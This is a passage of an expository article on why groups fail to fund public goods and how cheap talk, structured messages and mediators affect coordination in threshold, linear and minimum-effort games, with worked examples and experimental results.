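# Mediators and structured communication in public goods coordination

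## Why do groups fail to fund a good that all of them want?

A public good, such as a flood wall or a village water system, benefits all members of a group whether or not they paid for it. Each member therefore has a reason to leave the paying to others. Mancur Olson analyzed this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) and argued that the larger a group is, the further it will fall short of providing what its members want. Many people also hold back because they are not confident that enough others will pay, even though they would pay if they were. Game theorists call this strategic uncertainty, which means not knowing what the other players will do even when everybody knows the rules and the payoffs.

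Researchers who study public goods coordination ask whether a group can remove that uncertainty without forcing anyone to pay. Members can talk, which economists call cheap talk when messages cost nothing, bind nobody and cannot be verified. They can also use structured communication, which follows set steps such as a vote and then a pledge, or turn to a mediator, a third party who receives private messages and makes announcements or recommendations but cannot enforce them. How much these methods can help depends on why the group was failing, which differs between the two games that experimenters use most.

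### Free-riding in the linear game

In a linear public goods game each of *n* players receives an endowment *E* and chooses how much of it, *c*, to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally, so that a player earns

*E* − *c* + *a* × (everybody's contributions added together), where *a* is less than 1 and *n* × *a* is more than 1.

Each player gets back an amount *a* for every unit that anybody contributes. If five players share a pot that the experimenter doubles, *a* is 0.4. A player who gives one unit then gets 0.4 back and is 0.6 worse off, while the five together turn one unit into two. The loss is the same whatever the others do, so a player who cares only about money gives nothing. "Nobody gives" is the only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. *Voluntary provision of public goods* (Bagnoli,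 Ben-David and McKee, 1992) describes the game as essentially a prisoner's dilemma.

Better information about other people does not stop pure free-riding. A selfish player who learns for certain that the other four group members will give everything still keeps their own money.

### Coordination failure in the threshold game

Many public goods, such as flood walls, are useless unless completed. In a threshold public goods game, the group gets the good only if contributions reach a set minimum. In *Full agreement and the provision of threshold public goods*, Alberti and Cartwright (2016) write a player's payoff as *E* − *c* + *V* if the group reaches the threshold, where *E* is the player's endowment, *c* is their contribution, and *V* is the good's value to them. If the total falls short, the experimenter refunds all contributions and the payoff is *E*. In versions without refunds, players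 lose whatever they contributed if the group misses the threshold.

Take a no-refund game with three people. Each values the good at 10, paying costs 4, and the group gets the good if at least two of them pay. What one person earns depends on how many of the other two pay:

| | Neither of the others pays | One of the others pays | Both of the others pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| This person pays | −4 | 6 | 6 |
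| This person does not pay | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Nobody paying is an equilibrium, because anyone who paid alone would lose 4. Exactly two people paying is also an equilibrium, because each payer earns 6 and would drop to 0 by withdrawing, while the third person earns 10 and would drop to 6 by joining in. There are three equilibria of this kind, one for each possible pair. The other cases are not equilibria, because if all three pay, any one of them would do better to stop, and a lone payer would do better to keep the 4.

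Everyone prefers any of the two-payer equilibria, where they earn 6 or 10, to the one in which nobody pays and they earn 0. A group that ends up at zero has suffered a coordination failure. Devetag and Ortmann (2006) point out in *When and Why?* that researchers use this term both for a group that settles on an equilibrium worse for its members than another and for a group whose choices do not form an equilibrium at all, as when one person pays alone. Each of the three would still like to free-ride and earn 10, but unlike in the linear game, a payer whose money is needed has no incentive to withdraw it.

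Nothing in the rules picks out a pair, though. Three strangers who cannot talk, and who have no way of telling themselves apart, have no basis for sorting into two payers and one non-payer. Theorists therefore ask what happens if all three behave alike and each pays with the same probability *p*. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, set out the exact conditions, building on a model that Palfrey and Rosenthal published in 1984. A person's payment changes the outcome only when exactly one of the other two pays. Either of the two could be that one, so the chance is 2*p*(1 − *p*). Paying brings 10 times this chance and costs 4. A person is indifferent, and so willing to pay some of the time and not the rest, when

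10 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 4, that is, 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 0.4.

Rearranging gives *p*² − *p* + 0.2 = 0, with solutions *p* = (1 ± √0.2)/2, or about 0.28 and 0.72. The chance that at least two of the three pay is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, which comes to about 19% for the lower value and 81% for the higher one. The full spread of outcomes looks like this:

| | Each pays with probability 0.28 | Each pays with probability 0.72 |
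|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 38% | 2% |
| One person pays and loses 4 | 43% | 17% |
| Exactly two pay | 17% | 43% |
| All three pay | 2% | 38% |
| The group gets the good | 19% | 81% |
| Average earnings per person | 0.76 | 5.24 |

Even in the better case, the group goes without the good nearly one time in five and collects an unneeded payment nearly two times in five. Members earn 5.24 on average, less than the 6 that each payer earns when exactly two pay, so every member would rather be a designated payer than leave the matter to chance.

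The value 0.72 is also more stable than 0.28. If people become slightly more willing to pay than 0.72, each payment is less likely to be decisive, so paying loses money on average and willingness falls back. Around 0.28, a small rise makes each payment more likely to be decisive, so willingness keeps growing, while a small fall sends it to zero. A group that cannot communicate will therefore tend towards either a willingness of 0.72 each or no payments, depending on where it starts.

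A high enough cost or a large enough group can rule out funding the good altogether. The expression 2*p*(1 − *p*) never exceeds one half, so if paying cost more than 5, "nobody pays" would be the only equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike, even though two designated payers would each still gain 4 at a cost of 6. Nöldeke and Peña prove that when the threshold stays fixed and the group grows, the best such equilibrium gives each member a lower payoff and delivers the good less often. In the example, adding a fourth person lowers the chance of success from 81% to about 63%, and with eight or more people, "nobody pays" is the only such equilibrium. These results come from a model of identical people who play once, and experiments may not match them.

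### What a member may not know

Everyone in the example knows the cost, the value and the threshold, but the group can still fail. The only thing they don't know is what the others will choose.

Outside such examples, people are often also unsure of each other's costs or preferences. Suppose a good is worth 10 to each of three people, and two of them must pay to get it. Paying costs each person either 4 or 12, with equal probability, and each knows only their own cost. Nobody will pay 12 for a good worth 10 to them. If everyone with a cost of 4 pays, each payment is decisive half the time, so paying is worthwhile, and the group gets the good half the time. The rest of the time, at least two people have a cost of 12. Better predictions of behaviour would then save a lone payer from wasting 4, but they would not produce the good, even though it is worth 30 to the group and would cost at most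 24.

Members may also be unsure how much the good costs or how much it is worth. In *Group size and common value public goods* (2026), for example, the return on contributions is uncertain and each player sees only a private signal of it. In such cases, members need information about the good, which a promise to pay does not provide.

Uncertainty about what others will choose can greatly reduce cooperation by itself. In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021) studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma, not a public goods game, in which ongoing cooperation was below 1%. It rose to 80% when players could chat freely beforehand.

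### Threshold experiments without communication

Spiller and Bolle (2017), in *Experimental investigations of binary threshold public good games*, tested a game similar to the three-person example. Their groups had four members, who could not talk and were reshuffled after every round. In one treatment, half the players had a value of 10 and a cost of 4, and the other half had a value of 20 and a cost of 8. When the group needed two payers, the first type paid 49% of the time and the second 56%, compared with 46% in the best equilibrium where everyone pays with the same probability. When it needed three, the rates were 61% and 63%, well below the equilibrium rate of 78%.

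The near match at two payers is less impressive than it looks because individuals behaved very differently. In about a quarter of cases a subject paid in all eight rounds of a game, and in 14% of cases in none. The figures also measure how often subjects paid, not how often groups got the good. If choices within a group were independent, these payment rates would imply that groups got the good about 72% of the time with a threshold of two and about half the time with a threshold of three.

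Alberti and Cartwright put the typical success rate across threshold experiments at 40 to 60%, even among experienced players. They blame the difficulty of agreeing on who should pay how much, since most of these games let players choose an amount and the cost can be split in many ways. Refunds do not remove that difficulty. Bagnoli and colleagues let groups of five buy up to four units of a good, one after another, at 50 tokens each, and refunded contributions to any unit that fell short. The first three units were worth 100, 90 and 80 tokens to the group, each more than its cost. Yet groups whose members changed from period to period got as far as three units in only 38 of 79 periods. Because failed attempts were refunded, fear of losing money cannot be the whole explanation.

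In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group provided the good when players knew the exact threshold, but success was less common when they did not. So the 40 to 60% figure is a rough average over quite different designs, and I would not expect it to hold for any particular group.

### Failure with no free-riding at all

When a player in a threshold game keeps their money, the choice alone doesn't show whether they hope others will pay or doubt that they will. The minimum-effort game removes the first motive, because nobody can gain by choosing less than everyone else. It is not strictly a public goods game, but it resembles a threshold game in which everybody has to pay. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the classic experiment. Each player chose a number from 1 to 7,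 called effort, and earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number chosen in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. If all chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if all chose 1, each earned $0.70. A player who dropped to 6 while the others stayed at 7 would earn $1.20, but a player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned 10 cents.

Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, reports that in groups of 14 to 16 people who could not communicate, first choices were widely scattered and then fell quickly. Within ten rounds, 72% of the players had reached the lowest effort. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, in *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game*, report that none of the seven groups ever had a minimum effort above 4, and none kept its minimum above 1 for more than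 three rounds.

The players had understood the game. When the experimenters made effort free, so that choosing 7, the highest effort, carried no risk, 96% of players reached 7 within five rounds. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84% dropped to 1 within five rounds. Group size also mattered, and among pairs who stayed together, 90% of players reached 7 within seven rounds.

A simplified choice between 7 and 1 shows why size has this effect. Choosing 7 earns $1.30 if all the others choose 7 and $0.10 if anyone does not, while choosing 1 earns $0.70 for sure. Choosing 7 is therefore worth the risk only if the chance that *all* the others choose it is at least one half. With a single partner, that partner must be at least 50% likely to choose 7. With 14 others who decide independently, each must be about 95% likely to do so, which means a player can expect each of the others to choose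 7 and still be right to choose 1.

Researchers dispute how far this result generalises. Other experimenters have replicated the collapse with the same payoffs in groups of 6 to 14. But Devetag and Ortmann reviewed the later literature and concluded that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Players do better when effort costs less, when the best outcome pays much more, or when they have many rounds in which to explore. Similarly, in Spiller and Bolle's threshold games, average payment rates ran from 74% to nearly 100% when all four members had to pay, and were highest where the cost was a small share of the value. The classic experiment combined a large group with an expensive mistake, and it is best read as showing what strategic uncertainty can do under those conditions.

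### High and low givers in Honduran villages

Coordination can matter even in the linear game, where giving nothing is the selfish choice whatever others do. Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when they expect others to contribute more. In a group of such people, either high or low giving can sustain itself.

*Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025) reports an unusually large experiment with 2,591 people in 134 villages in western Honduras. Each person played ten rounds of a linear public goods game in a fixed, anonymous group of five. Each round, players received 12 lempiras, in a region where cash income is about 50 lempiras a day, and privately decided how much to contribute. The experimenters doubled the pot and split it equally among the group. Players could not communicate and did not know how many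 rounds there would be, but they saw the group's result after each one.

Average contributions fell from just over 7 lempiras to about 6, and after the third round they split into a low band and a high band. The number of people giving nothing rose from 165 to 224, while the number giving everything stayed at around 230. A statistical model that sorts players into two hidden states puts average giving at about 4 lempiras in the low state and 9 in the high one. From one round to the next, low players stayed low 99.1% of the time and high players stayed high 97.4% of the time, so high players were more likely to drop than low players were to rise. A direct comparison of the first and last rounds suggests more movement. Of the players who began above the first-round average, 31% finished below it, and 18% of those who began below it finished above.

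Villages where more players gave over 5.75 lempiras in the first round were also more likely to finish with high contributions, with even odds when the share of such players was about 60%. Papamichalis and colleagues interpret this as a critical mass, beyond which cooperation reinforces itself. I think they claim too much. The two paths describe individual players and the 60% describes whole villages, but people interacted only within their group of five. A village may start and end generous just because it contains more generous people. On average, players below 5.75 lempiras also raised their contributions from one round to the next and players above it lowered them, which is the opposite of what a tipping point at that amount would produce.

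The evidence on how players influenced each other is also mixed. Using one method, the researchers found that people gave almost one lempira more for each extra lempira in their groupmates' average contribution in the previous round, but another method showed no clear response. We can be more confident that differences between people appeared early and mostly lasted, and that seeing the group's results round after round led few low givers to give more.

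### Do thresholds change why people contribute?

In *Principles of Cooperation in Threshold Collective Action Problems*, Schröder, Krutaj and Gächter compare a linear game with several threshold games in a laboratory experiment with 624 participants. In some of the threshold games, missing the threshold also triggered a loss. Thresholds raised contributions, and losses raised them further. The researchers then tried to explain each person's behaviour by personal norms, perceived incentives, expectations about others and social preferences. Norms and perceived incentives varied strongly from game to game, but they predicted behaviour about equally well in all of them. This suggests that similar motives drive contributions in both kinds of game, even though only the threshold game gives a selfish player any reason to contribute.

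This is ongoing work from the University of Nottingham, and the 2026 conference abstract gives the direction of the effects but not their size or the groups' success rates. The success rates matter because a group can contribute more than it would in a linear game and still miss the threshold.

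## How can promises that bind nobody coordinate a group?

The three players in the threshold example hold back because a payment is wasted if neither of the others pays and unnecessary if both do. Talking can help in two ways, even though nobody has to keep their word. A player can give assurance ("I will pay if you will"), which makes the others more confident that they won't lose their money. Or the group can make an assignment ("Ana and Ben pay this time"), which settles who contributes.

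### Assurance and assignment

A group needs assurance most when everybody has to pay. Suppose the good is worth 10 to each of the three and requires each of them to pay 4. A player who pays earns 6 if both of the others pay and loses 4 otherwise, so paying is worthwhile when the chance that both pay is at least 40%. If the others decide independently, each must be about 63% likely to pay. A promise that raises Ana's confidence in each of the others above that level is enough to get her to pay.

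When two payments are enough, assurance alone can backfire. If Ana, Ben and Carla each convince the others that they will pay, each expects the good to be provided anyway and has a reason to keep the 4. An assignment avoids this by picking a two-payer equilibrium, such as Ana and Ben paying while Carla keeps her money and earns 10. Nobody gains by departing from it alone, so the agreement needs no enforcement. Even if Ana is unsure of Ben, she should pay as long as Carla stays out and she thinks Ben is at least 40% likely to pay.

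The hard part is agreeing on who gets Carla's place. Farrell and Rabin's survey *Cheap Talk* (1996) discusses a similar conflict in the "battle of the sexes", a game in which two people want to spend the evening together but each prefers a different venue. If each announces their own favourite, the messages don't settle where to go. Agranov's *Communication in Games* describes an experiment on this game in which pairs coordinated 48% of the time without messages, 55% when both players announced a plan at once, and 95% when only one could. The speaker can also use the position selfishly. In another experiment Agranov describes, groups of three needed one volunteer, and one member could tell the others whether they intended to volunteer. Most of these speakers said they would not, one of the others usually volunteered instead, and the speaker took all the gains.

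Players can gain from talking even if they end up giving in. Farrell and Rabin cite a theorem by Rabin on games with enough rounds of talk. In every plausible equilibrium, a player can expect at least what they would earn in the other player's favourite equilibrium, because the worst they can do is give in. The theorem does not cover three-person groups, but the same reasoning applies, since giving in means being a payer, which is still better than leaving the matter to chance. A group that plays repeatedly can also take turns, so that over three rounds each member would pay twice and average 7.33.

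### Groups that named their own payers

Van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes (1983) report a threshold public goods experiment in *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems*. Each member could give a fixed sum of money, and the group received the good only if a set number of members gave. Groups that could talk decided for themselves exactly how many payers they needed and who would pay, which van de Kragt and colleagues call designating a minimal contributing set. Groups that did this always produced the good, with almost no wasted payments.

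Groups that faced the same problem in silence fell short 35% of the time. Slightly over half of the silent groups that succeeded collected more than they needed, so a little under a third of all silent groups collected exactly what they needed. Designation also made people feel less at risk and less torn about what they ought to do.

Van de Kragt and colleagues suggest that non-binding promises work because each named person knows that the good depends on their payment and that the other named people are in the same position. They call this "criticalness". Adding a spare payer as insurance undermines it. If a group that needs two payments names three people, those three are back in the original game. If each is 95% reliable, a payment is decisive only 9.5% of the time, so paying brings an expected gain of 0.95 at a cost of 4.

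Without a spare, the group needs every named person to pay, which is harder to achieve as the number grows. With the same cost and value and ten named payers, each would have to be about 90% reliable for paying to be worthwhile. Van de Kragt and colleagues accept that unreasonable members become a bigger problem in larger groups, though they argue that groups can adapt. For large groups whose members have private information, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) prove in *Organizing for Collective Action* that a simple organisation based on volunteers comes close to the best possible result. Even so, the chance of success in their model tends to either one or zero as the group grows, depending on how quickly the required share of contributors falls.

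The 1983 experiment is strong evidence that people will find an assignment if they can talk. It is weaker evidence of how much the assignment itself contributed, because the silent groups also lacked other parts of conversation, such as promises, persuasion and getting to know each other.

### When is a promise worth believing?

Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for a statement about what the speaker will do. A message is *self-committing* if a speaker who expects to be believed would want to carry it out. It is *self-signaling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. They regard a message that passes both tests as highly credible.

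Suppose Ana tells Ben, "You and I will pay." If she expects Ben to believe her and pay, she earns 6 by paying and 0 by not paying, so the message is self-committing. If she secretly plans to keep her money and Ben believes her and pays alone, she gets 0, the same as if Ben had kept his money too. The lie hurts Ben without helping her. But if she said, "Let's all three pay," and persuaded both Ben and Carla, she could keep her money and earn 10. Naming exactly as many payers as the group needs therefore removes the incentive to make a false promise as well as the incentive to break a true one.

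A message can pass both tests and still be ignored. Any game with cheap talk also has an equilibrium in which everybody ignores every message, since there is no point in choosing words carefully if nobody pays attention to them. Farrell and Rabin think this is absurd among people who share a language. They assume instead that listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. We need experiments to find out how far people behave this way.

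### Aumann's objection

The economist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that a promise can be self-committing and still tell the listener nothing. His example is a version of the stag hunt, a two-player game in which hunters can catch a stag only together. Each hunter's payoffs are:

| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 9 | 0 |
| Hunt rabbits | 8 | 7 |

Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting rabbits. But a hunter who plans to catch rabbits earns 8 instead of 7 if the other goes after the stag, so they will say "I will hunt stag" just as readily as an honest hunter. The listener learns only what the speaker wants them to do, which they already knew, and should hunt stag only if at least 87.5% sure the other will too. The same problem arises with a public good whenever people who keep their money still gain from other people's contributions.

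Joseph Farrell had already replied in 1988 that it matters whether the speaker acts or speaks first. Aumann's argument is compelling if the speaker chooses an action before sending a message. If the message comes first, a speaker who promises to hunt stag and expects to be believed does best to keep the promise, because hunting stag together earns 9 and hunting rabbits while the partner hunts stag earns 8. Only a speaker who expects disbelief has a reason to hunt rabbits. Trust and distrust are therefore both consistent, and the theory does not determine which will prevail.

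Ellingsen and Östling (2009), in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, model inexperienced players who reason only a limited number of steps about each other. When one player sends a message, coordination on an equilibrium never falls and sometimes rises, although average payoffs can drop. When both send messages, payoffs rise further in some games and fall in others.

Two experiments on versions of the stag hunt tested the objection and got conflicting results. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997), 160 people in Manchester played for ten rounds against a new opponent each time. In both games the risky choice earned 1,000 points if both players took it and 0 otherwise. In one game the safe choice earned 800 whatever the other player did, so nobody gained by misleading anyone. In the other, which is Aumann's case, it earned 700 if the other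 player also chose it and 900 if the other took the risk. In the sessions with communication, both players announced an intention at the same time.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, had 252 people in Barcelona play Aumann-type games and, for comparison, a prisoner's dilemma. Only one player in each pair sent a message, by marking a slip of paper. Some senders did this before choosing an action and others afterwards.

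| Game | Both took the better but riskier option, without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, nobody gains by misleading | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, Aumann's case | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness, Aumann's case, message before action | 16% | 86% |
| Charness, Aumann's case, action before message | 13% | 38% |

In Manchester, when both players had announced the risky choice, both followed through 93% of the time in the first game and 25% of the time in Aumann's case. Talk raised the share of pairs whose choices did not match from 27% to 47% in Aumann's case, but lowered it from 30% to 13.5% in the first game.

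Charness found that people mostly told the truth and believed each other when the message came before the action. When the action came first, two of the six groups of players settled on the better outcome almost completely, two quickly abandoned it and two stayed mixed. That supports Farrell's point about timing, though the six groups varied so much that their results did not differ significantly from play without messages in a cautious statistical test.

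The payoffs do not explain the disagreement between the two studies, because 84% of pairs reached the better outcome when Charness reran the second Manchester game with one-way written messages. Other differences include the number of people speaking, the use of pen and paper instead of a keyboard, and the student population, and Charness does not claim to know which mattered. Aumann identified a real weakness in such promises, but people in some settings rightly trust them anyway.

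### The same promise in a linear game

A promise to contribute fails both of Farrell and Rabin's tests when selfish people play a linear game. Suppose Ana persuades the other four players in the five-player game, where each unit contributed returns 0.4 to every member, that she will give everything. She still gains 0.6 from each unit she keeps, so her promise is not self-committing. It is not self-signaling either, because she gains 0.4 from every unit the others give and wants them to believe her whatever she plans to do. Even a listener who believes her has no selfish reason to contribute.

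Charness's prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure with two players, supports this. Senders promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 cases and kept seven of those promises. Their partners evidently expected the promises to be broken, since only six cooperated after receiving one.

Promises that bind nobody can coordinate conditional cooperators, who want to match what others give. Suppose each of the five members feels every unit by which they give less than the others as a loss of 0.7. Matching the others costs 0.6 per unit and avoids 0.7 of discomfort, so a member will give 10 if they expect everyone else to give 10, and nothing if they expect everyone else to give nothing. Any common level of giving is now an equilibrium, and "I will give 10 if you do" is a promise the speaker would want to keep. Farrell and Rabin similarly note that people who play the prisoner's dilemma for moderate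 stakes behave as if it were a coordination game.

This only helps if members can tell conditional cooperators from selfish members. Selfish members gain from making the same promises, so a weaker form of Aumann's objection still applies. How far people should trust a promise depends on how many selfish members they think there are.

Some evidence suggests that people match their contributions to what they expect others to give. Kurzban et al. (2001) note that, across a number of experiments, people who expected more from their groupmates also gave more, but that the direction of causality is open to question. Someone who has decided to give may assume that others will too.

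Some people reassure their group by giving in every round, which is harder to fake than a promise because it costs money. Kellogg Insight's *Consistent Contributors* describes research by Murnighan and Weber on people who did this in a public goods game. Their groups earned more than others, apparently because conditional cooperators became less afraid of giving alone. However, the consistent givers emerged on their own, so some may have kept giving because their groupmates were already responding well.

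### What people believe after talking

If talk works by reducing strategic uncertainty, a conversation should make people more confident about what others will do. Andres (2023), in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, measured this confidence directly with 132 students in Potsdam. Like a public goods game, the prisoner's dilemma involves a tension between private and joint gain.

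Two players each earned 90 points in a round if both cooperated and 80 if both defected. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 100. The cooperator earned 70 in one version and 0 in the other, so cooperating with a defector instead of also defecting lost a player 10 points in the first version and 80 in the second. After every round there was a 75% chance of another. Each student played five of these repeated games, each with a new partner, and in half of the treatments the pair could chat for 60 seconds beforehand. In the first and last games, after the students had made their own first choice but before they saw their partner's, Andres asked them how likely they thought their partner was to cooperate.

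| | Small loss, no chat | Small loss, chat | Large loss, no chat | Large loss, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average belief that the partner would cooperate, first game | 55% | 82% | 35% | 85% |
| Same, last game | 41% | 82% | 16% | 68% |
| Students who cooperated in the opening round, first game | 53% | 90% | 36% | 87% |
| Same, last game | 53% | 100% | 19% | 70% |

Andres's model assumes that players either always defect or cooperate until their partner defects, and that a game lasts four rounds on average. If the partner is a cooperator, a player earns 360 points by cooperating and 340 by defecting. If the partner always defects, cooperating in the first round loses the player 10 points in the small-loss game and 80 in the large-loss game. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile in the small-loss game if the player is at least one-third confident that the partner will cooperate, and in the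 large-loss game if the player is at least 80% confident.

With a large loss, a minute of chat raised players' average belief that their partner would cooperate from far below the 80% mark to just above it. By the last game that belief had fallen to 68%, and cooperation had fallen too. Even among people who could chat, cooperation in the last game was lower when the loss was large. This suggests they still doubted their partners, since the size of the loss would not matter to players who were certain. In the last small-loss game with chat, all 30 students cooperated, but on average they put the chance that their partner would do so at only 82%.

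These figures are limited as evidence about causes because the students stated their beliefs after choosing, and Andres did not pay them for accuracy. Those who had just cooperated may have reported more faith in their partner to justify the choice. The gap between the chat and no-chat treatments is probably too large for this to explain all of it.

Ellingsen, Östling and Wengström (2018, *How does communication affect beliefs in one-shot games with complete information?*) also found that messages significantly changed beliefs and behaviour in eight games that pairs played once. Senders used messages both to coordinate and to deceive. Messages had this effect even in games that players could solve without them by ruling out bad choices one after another.

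### Beliefs, promise-keeping or group identity?

People might also cooperate after talking for reasons that have little to do with predicting each other. They may dislike breaking their word, or the conversation may make them feel part of a group whose welfare they care about. Each explanation predicts a different pattern, so researchers can tell them apart.

If talk works by changing beliefs, it should help most where a person's best choice depends on what others do, and a listener should respond to a credible message without having promised anything. If it works because people keep promises, the people who change their behaviour should be those who made promises, and they should keep them even when breaking them would earn more. If it works by building group identity, chat unrelated to the money should also raise contributions, and the extra generosity should not extend to outsiders.

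The experiments with fixed messages count against promise-keeping as the main explanation. Clark and colleagues had people complete the same sentence, "I intend to choose", in both games. People who announced the risky choice then made it 87% of the time in one game and 45% in Aumann's game. A dislike of breaking one's word would not produce such a gap, since keeping it was only slightly harder to justify in Aumann's game, where it required 87.5% confidence in the other player instead of 80%. Charness's prisoner's dilemma results support the same conclusion. But choosing a word on a screen or marking a slip of paper may create a much weaker obligation than a promise in one's own words.

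Agranov reports a relatively strong consensus that talk raises cooperation in social dilemmas, including the linear public goods game, where a selfish player gives nothing whatever they expect others to do. Beliefs alone therefore cannot explain the effect. People must also either come to want something different or already be willing to match what others give. Agranov suggests that talk both reduces uncertainty and draws attention to shared norms, which shape what people expect of each other.

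Agranov also raises a puzzle about group size. If talk mainly reduces uncertainty, she would expect it to help less in larger groups, but a meta-analysis of social dilemma experiments by Daniel Balliet found that it helped more. This may still be consistent with the belief explanation, because larger groups start with more uncertainty for talk to remove. In the simplified minimum-effort choice, a player with one partner should take the risk if that partner is 70% likely to do the same, so talk that raised the figure to 97% would not change the player's best choice. With 14 others, the player should play it safe if each is 70% likely to take the risk, but should take it if each is 97% likely to.

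## Does free discussion work better than fixed messages?

Senders in Charness's experiment marked a slip of paper, while the groups that van de Kragt and colleagues studied could say anything they liked. The groups that talked freely did very well, but they were also playing a different game, so their success doesn't show whether open discussion works better than a fixed set of messages. Testing that requires keeping the game the same and changing only what people can say.

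### Yes-or-no messages in a three-person game

Palfrey and Rosenthal (1991), in *Testing for Effects of Cheap Talk in a Public Goods Game*, ran an early test with groups of three. Each member held an endowment whose value only they knew, and if two of the three gave theirs up, all three received a benefit. This is the two-payer game from the first section with a private cost, the value of the endowment given up. In one treatment, members chose at the same time. In the other, each could first send a yes-or-no message.

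Without messages, people behaved much as the equilibrium predicted. When they could communicate, members' decisions depended heavily on the messages they received, but the messages followed a less systematic pattern. Costa and Moreira (2012) report in *On the Limits of Cheap Talk for Public Good Provision* that communication did not make the groups more efficient.

Part of the difficulty is that separate yes-or-no messages often produce the wrong number of yeses. If "yes" means "I will pay", the group wants exactly two. If each of the three members independently says yes with the same probability *q*, the chance of exactly two yeses is 3*q*²(1 − *q*), which peaks at 4/9, or about 44%, when *q* is two-thirds. At that rate the group hears three yeses 30% of the time, and everyone then hopes to be the one who drops out, which is the original problem again. The other 26% of the time it hears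 one yes or none.

A better rule would be to excuse whoever's answer differed from everyone else's. If members picked yes or no at random, this rule would single out one person three times in four. But strangers who can only say yes or no cannot propose it to each other.

### Yes-or-no messages, numbers and open chat

Palfrey, Rosenthal and Roy (2017), in *How cheap talk enhances efficiency in threshold public goods games*, compared three kinds of message in a game with the same structure. Each group had three members, two of whom had to contribute for the group to get the good, and each member's cost of contributing was known only to that member. Before deciding, some groups exchanged yes-or-no messages simultaneously, some chose from a larger set of numerical messages, and some chatted freely by text.

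Only the open chat produced significant gains in efficiency. Groups are more efficient when they get the good more often, waste fewer contributions and have members with low costs contribute. Palfrey and colleagues also calculated the largest gain theoretically possible with each format, and the chat groups reached their limit.

That second result is surprising because it limits what people might achieve in an open conversation, which seems impossible to do. The calculation relies on mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which outcomes a group can reach when its members have private information and look after their own interests. It replaces the conversation with an imaginary impartial chair. Each member privately tells the chair their cost, and the chair privately tells each member whether to pay.

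When a conversation is in equilibrium, no member can gain by talking or acting differently. A chair who knew everyone's cost could work out what each member would have said, follow the conversation to its end and tell members to do what they would have done. Lying to the chair would be like talking as someone with a different cost, and ignoring the chair would be like acting differently after the talk, so a member could not gain from either. The chair can therefore achieve whatever a conversation can, with honest and obedient members, and no conversation can do better than the best the chair can do. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) uses the same relation for a different class of games, where players could also reach any equilibrium outcome of public cheap talk by communicating through a mediator.

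An invented example with simplified numbers shows where the ceiling comes from. The good is worth 10 to each of three people and requires two of them to contribute. Contributing costs each person either 2 or 8, with equal probability, and each person knows only their own cost.

If all members follow the same rule without communicating, they do best when those with a cost of 2 pay and those with a cost of 8 keep their money. The group then gets the good half the time, as in the first section's example of private costs.

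The ideal plan would name the two members with the lowest costs to pay, breaking ties by lot. But a member with a cost of 2 would lie to a chair who used that plan, because someone who admits to a low cost pays 92% of the time, someone who claims a high cost pays only 42% of the time, and the group gets the good either way. The chair therefore has to make lying risky. The least wasteful way is to cancel the project in 6 out of every 13 cases where all three members claim a high cost, so that a low-cost member gains nothing by exaggerating.

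| How the group decides | Chance of getting the good | Average earnings per person |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 50% | 4.00 |
| Two payers chosen by lot, ignoring costs | 100% | 6.67 |
| Best plan that gives nobody a reason to lie | 94% | 7.15 |
| Two cheapest payers, if everyone could see the costs | 100% | 7.42 |

No conversation among selfish members can raise average earnings above 7.15 in this example, because getting closer to 7.42 would require them to tell the truth against their own interest. Drawing two names from a hat, which uses no information about costs, raises average earnings from 4.00 to 6.67, about 85% of the way to 7.15. A group needs to settle who pays, and open chat suits this because someone can write "you two pay this time" and the others can answer. Information about costs would be more valuable if costs varied more or sometimes exceeded 10.

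The ceiling applies to self-interested players, and the chat groups may have reached it without reasoning as the theory assumes. Some members may have been more honest about their costs than was in their interest, while others wasted payments or broke promises, and these effects could have offset each other.

### Why a longer menu of messages adds so little

Costa and Moreira prove that, in one kind of threshold game, letting players send numbers works no better than letting them say yes or no. Two players can each contribute any amount, and they get the good if their contributions add up to its cost. Each knows only what the good is worth to them, and neither values it enough to pay for it alone. Under the assumptions of the model, nobody contributes anything in the only equilibrium without messages. Yes-or-no messages create equilibria in which the players sometimes get the good. As long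 as players report truthfully, a longer finite list of messages doesn't make this any more likely.

A player who admits to valuing the good more will end up paying more for it. Suppose the good costs 110 and each of two players values it at anything from 0 to 100, with all values equally likely. With yes-or-no messages, each player can say yes if the good is worth at least 55 to them, and each pays 55 if both say yes. They get the good about 20% of the time, although their combined value exceeds the cost about 40% of the time.

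A finer menu of messages can fail to rescue the missing cases because some players gain by understating their value. Suppose players whose value is between 40 and 55 are meant to say "maybe" and those above 80 "very much", and a "very much" player pays 70 when paired with a "maybe" player, who pays 40. A player who values the good at 60 and says "yes" earns 5 whenever the other player says "yes" or "very much", an average of 2.25. Saying "maybe" earns them 20 whenever the other player says "very much", an average of 4, so they say "maybe" instead.

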